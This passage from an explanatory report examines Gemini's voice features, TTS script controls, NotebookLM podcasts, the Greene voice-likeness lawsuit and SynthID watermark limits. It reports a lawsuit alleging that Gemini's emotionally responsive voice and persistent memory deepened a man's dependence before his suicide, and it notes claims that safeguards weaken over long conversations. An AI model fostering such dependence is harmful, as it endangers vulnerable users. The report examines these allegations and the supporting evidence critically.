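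The answer affects what the father can prove. If his son was speaking to a cascade with no emotion classifier, the claim about emotion detection would be factually wrong. The claim that a lifelike voice deepened the son's dependence could still hold, because a cascade can sound lifelike too.

Voice was only one of several things that changed that summer. In August 2025, Google also made Gemini's memory automatic and persistent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy group, told Chow that this was a potential factor, since safeguards seem to weaken as conversations get longer. Joseph Miller, who directs the campaign group PauseAI UK, said Google's safety framework for Gemini 2.5 included no testing for manipulation or psychosis.

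In May 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the father's claims are nominally about Gemini's design but really about its output (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). American product liability law developed around physical goods, and applying it to ideas and their expression raises free speech questions under the First Amendment. Google also argued that the father's claims under California's unfair competition law had no basis (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

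Google's distinction is harder to apply to a voice than to text. Persistent memory and an emotionally responsive voice are features Google chose to build, and they are present whatever the conversation is about. But a native audio model generates the wording and the delivery together, so Google could argue that a tender tone is as much part of the output as the words.

### Experiments on voice and emotional reliance

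One death can't show whether voice makes people in general more dependent on chatbots. Randomised experiments can provide better evidence. The best-known is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging, expressive voice. They also varied whether people discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked.

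The results for voice were mixed. At first, people who used either voice appeared less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. These advantages shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Across all groups, people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

Fang and colleagues did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show which caused the other. Lonely people may have talked to ChatGPT more. The benefits of voice also faded with heavy use, but for the same reason, the study doesn't show that heavy use was the cause.

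For Gemini, the trial is mainly a warning against assumptions. It tested another company's product, and it compared styles of speaking, so it can't isolate the effect of detecting a user's emotions. It also lasted four weeks, while Jonathan Gavalas talked to Gemini for roughly two months, and an average over 981 people could easily hide severe harm to one of them. The trial therefore neither supports nor undermines the father's account of what happened to his son.

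Voice could matter more over longer periods. Jargon reported that Google has said people have longer conversations with Gemini when they speak to it. She also cites researchers in Germany and Denmark who suggest that voice may blur the boundary between humans and chatbots and so worsen psychological harms, though this is a theory rather than an experimental result. Testing it on Gemini would require randomly assigning people to versions with and without affective dialog and following the heaviest users for months. If the ChatGPT results also held for Gemini, a flatter voice would not be a reliable safeguard, because the benefits faded most among heavy users of ChatGPT's neutral voice.

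## Scripted speech, podcasts and the question of whose voice it is

A TTS model receives only text, so it can't hear a debtor sobbing and adjust its tone. The developer has to decide in advance how the speech should sound.

### Directing a two-speaker script

Suppose a local radio station wants two synthetic presenters, Ana and Ben, to discuss a new bus timetable. On Google's cloud platform, the developer fills in two fields. The prompt field holds directions that the model shouldn't read out, such as "Say the following as a conversation between friends, with Ben getting annoyed." The text field holds the script, with a presenter's name and a colon before each line. Ana announces that the last bus now leaves at nine, and Ben replies, "Nine? [uhm] The film ends at ten." The bracketed "uhm" is a cue to hesitate. An example in Google Cloud's *Gemini-TTS* puts the cue "[extremely fast]" before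 a legal disclaimer, and the same cue would suit Ana's last line, about public holidays.

The developer then assigns each name one of 30 prebuilt voices, such as Kore for Ana and Charon for Ben. The developer can also send the script as a structured list of turns. Google Cloud suggests this format for dates and addresses, which the model then reads as a person would. The model speaks a free-form script exactly as written.

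Flash and Pro offer the same voices and accept the same kinds of script. Google Cloud suggests the more expensive Pro for podcasts and audiobooks, and Flash when speed matters more. It also listed a preview of a smaller model, Flash Lite TTS, which handles only one speaker at a time.

The December 2025 update replaced the May versions of Flash and Pro in the Gemini API. Solovyev (2025) writes in *Improving Gemini Text-to-Speech models for better control and capabilities* that the new versions follow style prompts more closely, adjust their pace to the content and keep each character's voice consistent through a dialogue. In one demonstration, a storyteller struggles with a locked door, and the prompt asks for a nervous tone that speeds up into excitement and relief. Google posted the May and December readings side by side. Solovyev gives no listener ratings or error rates for the update or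 for the difference between Flash and Pro.

On the cloud platform, the models can stream audio as they generate it, but they start only after the developer has sent the whole text. In a cascade, where a text model writes its reply a few words at a time, the developer has to wait for the full reply or send each sentence as a separate request.

### Limits on length and language

Each of the two fields on the cloud platform holds up to 4,000 bytes. An English letter takes one byte, so the text field fits roughly 650 words, or four to five minutes of speech. A Hindi or Thai character normally takes three bytes, so only about 1,300 fit. The platform also cuts off any recording at about 655 seconds.

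Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Text-to-Speech* lists the Gemini API's limits as 8,192 input tokens and 16,384 output tokens. Google has not disclosed how its audio codec works, but if the 655-second cut-off reflects the same output limit, the model generates 25 tokens per second of speech. Each token would then cover 40 milliseconds, or 960 samples at the usual rate of 24,000 samples per second.

In the Gemini API, text-to-speech input can hold several thousand English words, but the 655-second output limit allows only about 1,600 at an ordinary speaking pace. An audiobook producer would have to split most chapters and check that the narrator sounds the same in every piece.

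Google's counts of TTS languages appear to conflict, with over 80 in the technical report and more than 24 in Bapna and Sainath. Google Cloud's list from late 2025 probably explains the difference, as it has 24 generally available entries and 63 in preview. But these 87 entries are regional varieties, including four of English, and they cover fewer than 80 distinct languages. American and Indian English were generally available, while British English and Mandarin were still in preview.

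### Podcasts without a script

Google's software writes the script for NotebookLM's Audio Overviews, though users can give instructions about what the two hosts should cover. Google launched the feature in September 2024, and that December Spotify used it to make listeners personal podcasts about their year in music. By June 2025, Bapna and Sainath wrote, Google was using its Gemini 2.5 audio models in Audio Overviews.

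Early reviewers found the hosts more convincing than their conversation. A writer for the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation, uploaded Spanish interviews with children and their parents and got back an English dialogue in which the hosts' enthusiasm "rivaled the banality of their observations". In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026), Mike Pesca, host of the podcast The Gist, complained of "surface-level" banter. A better TTS model could make such lines sound more natural, but it wouldn't improve their content.

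Solovyev suggests TTS for e-learning modules in several languages. With TTS, a teacher can write the script and decide exactly what students hear. A teacher who uses an Audio Overview instead has to check how the hosts' discussion presents the reading.

### Cloning, resemblance and impersonation

The 2.5 TTS models don't offer voice cloning, which uses recordings of a particular person to make a synthetic voice that sounds like them. The models accept only text, and the developer selects a voice by name, so a radio station couldn't upload recordings of a popular presenter for the model to copy. It could describe the presenter's accent and pace in the prompt, but the model would apply them to a stock voice such as Charon.

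A stock voice such as Charon may still resemble a real person, and with enough listeners, somebody will probably think it sounds like someone they know. The resemblance is usually a coincidence, but a company could also hire an actor because the actor sounds like someone famous.

Impersonation doesn't require a similar voice. A caller who says "This is your bank's fraud team" can use almost any calm voice, because few customers know what the fraud team sounds like. Blocking voice cloning wouldn't stop this kind of fraud. It also wouldn't affect the Thai telesales agent, which copied the human sales team's technique but not their voices.

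Live translation is a borderline case. When an English speaker talks to a Hindi speaker, the phone plays the English speaker's words in Hindi, and the English speaker hears the replies in English through headphones. The translation keeps each speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch, so the model copies part of how a real person sounds. Xu and Sainath don't mention timbre, the quality that makes two people singing the same note sound different. If the translation doesn't keep timbre too, it may sound like someone else imitating the speaker.

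The speaker also chose what to say, which makes translation very different from inventing words and attributing them to someone. But if a translation error turns "I can't promise" into "I can promise", the listener hears a commitment the speaker never made, with some of the speaker's own intonation. Consent is less clear in the continuous-listening mode, which translates the speech around the person wearing the headphones, because people nearby may not know that software is copying how they talk.

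### Greene v. Google

David Greene, who presented the American public radio programme Morning Edition for nearly a decade, sued Google and Alphabet in a California state court on 23 January 2026 over the voice of the male host of Audio Overviews. In autumn 2024, a former colleague had emailed Greene to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. Greene told the Inquirer that he listened to the host and was "completely freaked out".

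Greene alleges in his *Complaint* (2026) that Google trained its software on his recordings. He also alleges that, whatever its method, Google deliberately made the host sound so much like him that ordinary listeners believed it was him. He brought four state-law claims. Two concern the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity, and the others are for unfair competition and unjust enrichment.

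Google called the allegations baseless. José Castañeda, a spokesperson, said that the male voice "is based on a paid professional actor Google hired".

The resemblance can't have originated with the Gemini 2.5 speech models, because the colleague's email arrived months before Google showed them in May 2025. Greene alleges that the voice stayed the same after later updates, and his lawyers compared it with episodes he recorded in May and July 2025. If he is right, Google kept the voice while changing the technology behind it, which would suggest that Google wanted this particular voice. But that would be equally true whether the voice was a hired actor's or a copy of Greene's.

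In March 2026, Google moved the case to federal court. It argued that Greene was really complaining about the copying of his recordings, which would be a copyright dispute. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that assert equivalent rights, so winning this argument could have ended Greene's state-law claims.

Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument on 23 July in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). Breyer mainly distinguished NotebookLM's inputs from its output. Greene's claims rest on the output, a voice that allegedly sounds like his. Copyright can cover a recording of a performance, but a voice isn't fixed in any one recording and can't be copyrighted. Breyer contrasted the case with an earlier one, Laws v. Sony, in which the singer's whole complaint concerned the use of a sample of her song.

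The closest precedent was Midler v. Ford (1988). The defendants had permission to use a song but not Bette Midler's recording of it, so they hired another singer and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. Midler won her appeal. Google argued that her case was different because a human had imitated her. Breyer replied that the ruling concerned voice imitation in general, and sent Greene's case back to state court without deciding whether Google had imitated his voice.

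Midler also shows why hiring an actor isn't a complete defence, since the singer there was a paid professional too. Hiring one may still help Google against a statutory claim, because the Midler court read California's publicity statute as covering a person's actual voice, not an imitation. But the court allowed a separate common-law claim for deliberately imitating a widely known voice to sell a product. Much could therefore depend on how Google chose its actor and what instructions it gave. An email asking for "someone like David Greene" would be very damaging, while an ordinary casting call would help Google.

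Google argued in a demurrer that the lawsuit fails legally even if all its factual allegations are true. A California judge overruled the demurrer, as Coats reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026) on 29 October. Google now has to answer the claims, but the ruling doesn't establish that the voice is Greene's.

Other plaintiffs, including book narrators, have sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI or other voice technology. In August 2026, the companies were asking federal judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). A narrator whose voice doesn't appear in the output would have difficulty using Breyer's reasoning.

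### How strong is the resemblance?

Greene's technical evidence comes from an unnamed forensic software company, which compared the host's voice with recordings of Greene and reported a score of 53–60% on a scale from −100% to 100%. The company treats anything above 50% as relatively strong evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. The scale's midpoint is zero and the score isn't a probability, so 53–60% doesn't mean the odds of a match are only slightly better than even.

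The company found little or no similarity between the host and other NPR presenters, which suggests that the software wasn't merely responding to a public radio style. But the company's chief executive concluded that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice. A similarity score can't establish that, since an actor who naturally sounds like Greene could produce the same result. A better test would include recordings of Google's actor and of many unrelated men with similar voices. If the actor scored 90% and several of the others scored 55%, Greene's score would be much weaker evidence that the model was trained on his voice.

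Listeners disagree as well. Pesca, who used to work with Greene, recognised him immediately, and the Poynter writer thought the host sounded "eerily like" him. The Inquirer reported that other people online named the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or the hosts of the comedy podcast Armchair Expert. Greene also cites a review by the travel news site WIT as comparing the voice to his, but the passage he quotes mentions only the cadence of a "typical NPR explainer".

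Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Inquirer that Greene might win if a jury finds that the voice is fully his, but might lose if it is an archetypal presenter's voice that shares some of his traits. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, said that Greene doesn't have to prove that Google trained on his recordings, but that enough listeners must mistake the voice for his that it affects his reputation or earnings. A survey could test this by playing the host's voice to Morning Edition listeners and asking whom they hear, without suggesting Greene's name. His friends and colleagues know his voice unusually well, so their reactions are weaker evidence about the public.

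Greene argues that the association with NotebookLM makes his voice harder to license. There is a market for such licences; the text-to-speech company Speechify, for example, made deals with Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow. Greene also objects to hearing a voice that sounds like his say things he would never say, and a licence fee wouldn't repair that harm.

### SynthID and the scam call

An audio watermark like SynthID is a pattern of small changes to the sound. A detector measures how strongly the pattern is present and reports a watermark when the result passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches fainter watermarks but also flags more human recordings by mistake.

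Ordinary processing can weaken the watermark. Compressed formats such as MP3 save space partly by discarding details that people can't hear, which can include parts of an inaudible watermark. Phone lines can remove even more. The TTS models' audio can contain frequencies up to 12,000 hertz, but a traditional phone line carries only those up to about 3,400 hertz, so any part of the watermark above that is lost. Background noise can hide some of what remains, and a short clip gives the detector less to measure. Designers can make a watermark more durable by spreading it across the sound. Bapna and Sainath don't report how often Google's detector still finds SynthID after a phone call, compression or editing.

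Suppose a woman gets a call from someone who sounds roughly like her grandson. He says he has crashed a car, has a broken nose and needs money within the hour. She records the call, and someone with access to the detector finds no SynthID mark. The caller could be her grandson or a human impostor. He could also be using a synthetic voice from a company that doesn't add SynthID, or one from Google whose mark was lost over the phone line.

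She can learn little from a missing mark. Suppose 100 scam calls use human voices and 100 use synthetic ones, and 30 of the synthetic voices come from Google's models. If the mark survives in 80% of those 30, the detector finds 24 synthetic calls and misses 76. Of the 176 calls without a detected mark, 43% are synthetic, compared with 50% of all 200 calls. Even if the mark always survived, the figure would fall only to 41%.

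Finding a mark would be more informative, since it would be strong evidence that Google's software produced the audio, but it wouldn't prove fraud. If Google's live translation carries SynthID, as its other generated speech does, an honest grandson speaking through it would also set off the detector. The woman would do better to hang up and call her grandson on his usual number, which would also protect her from a human impostor.
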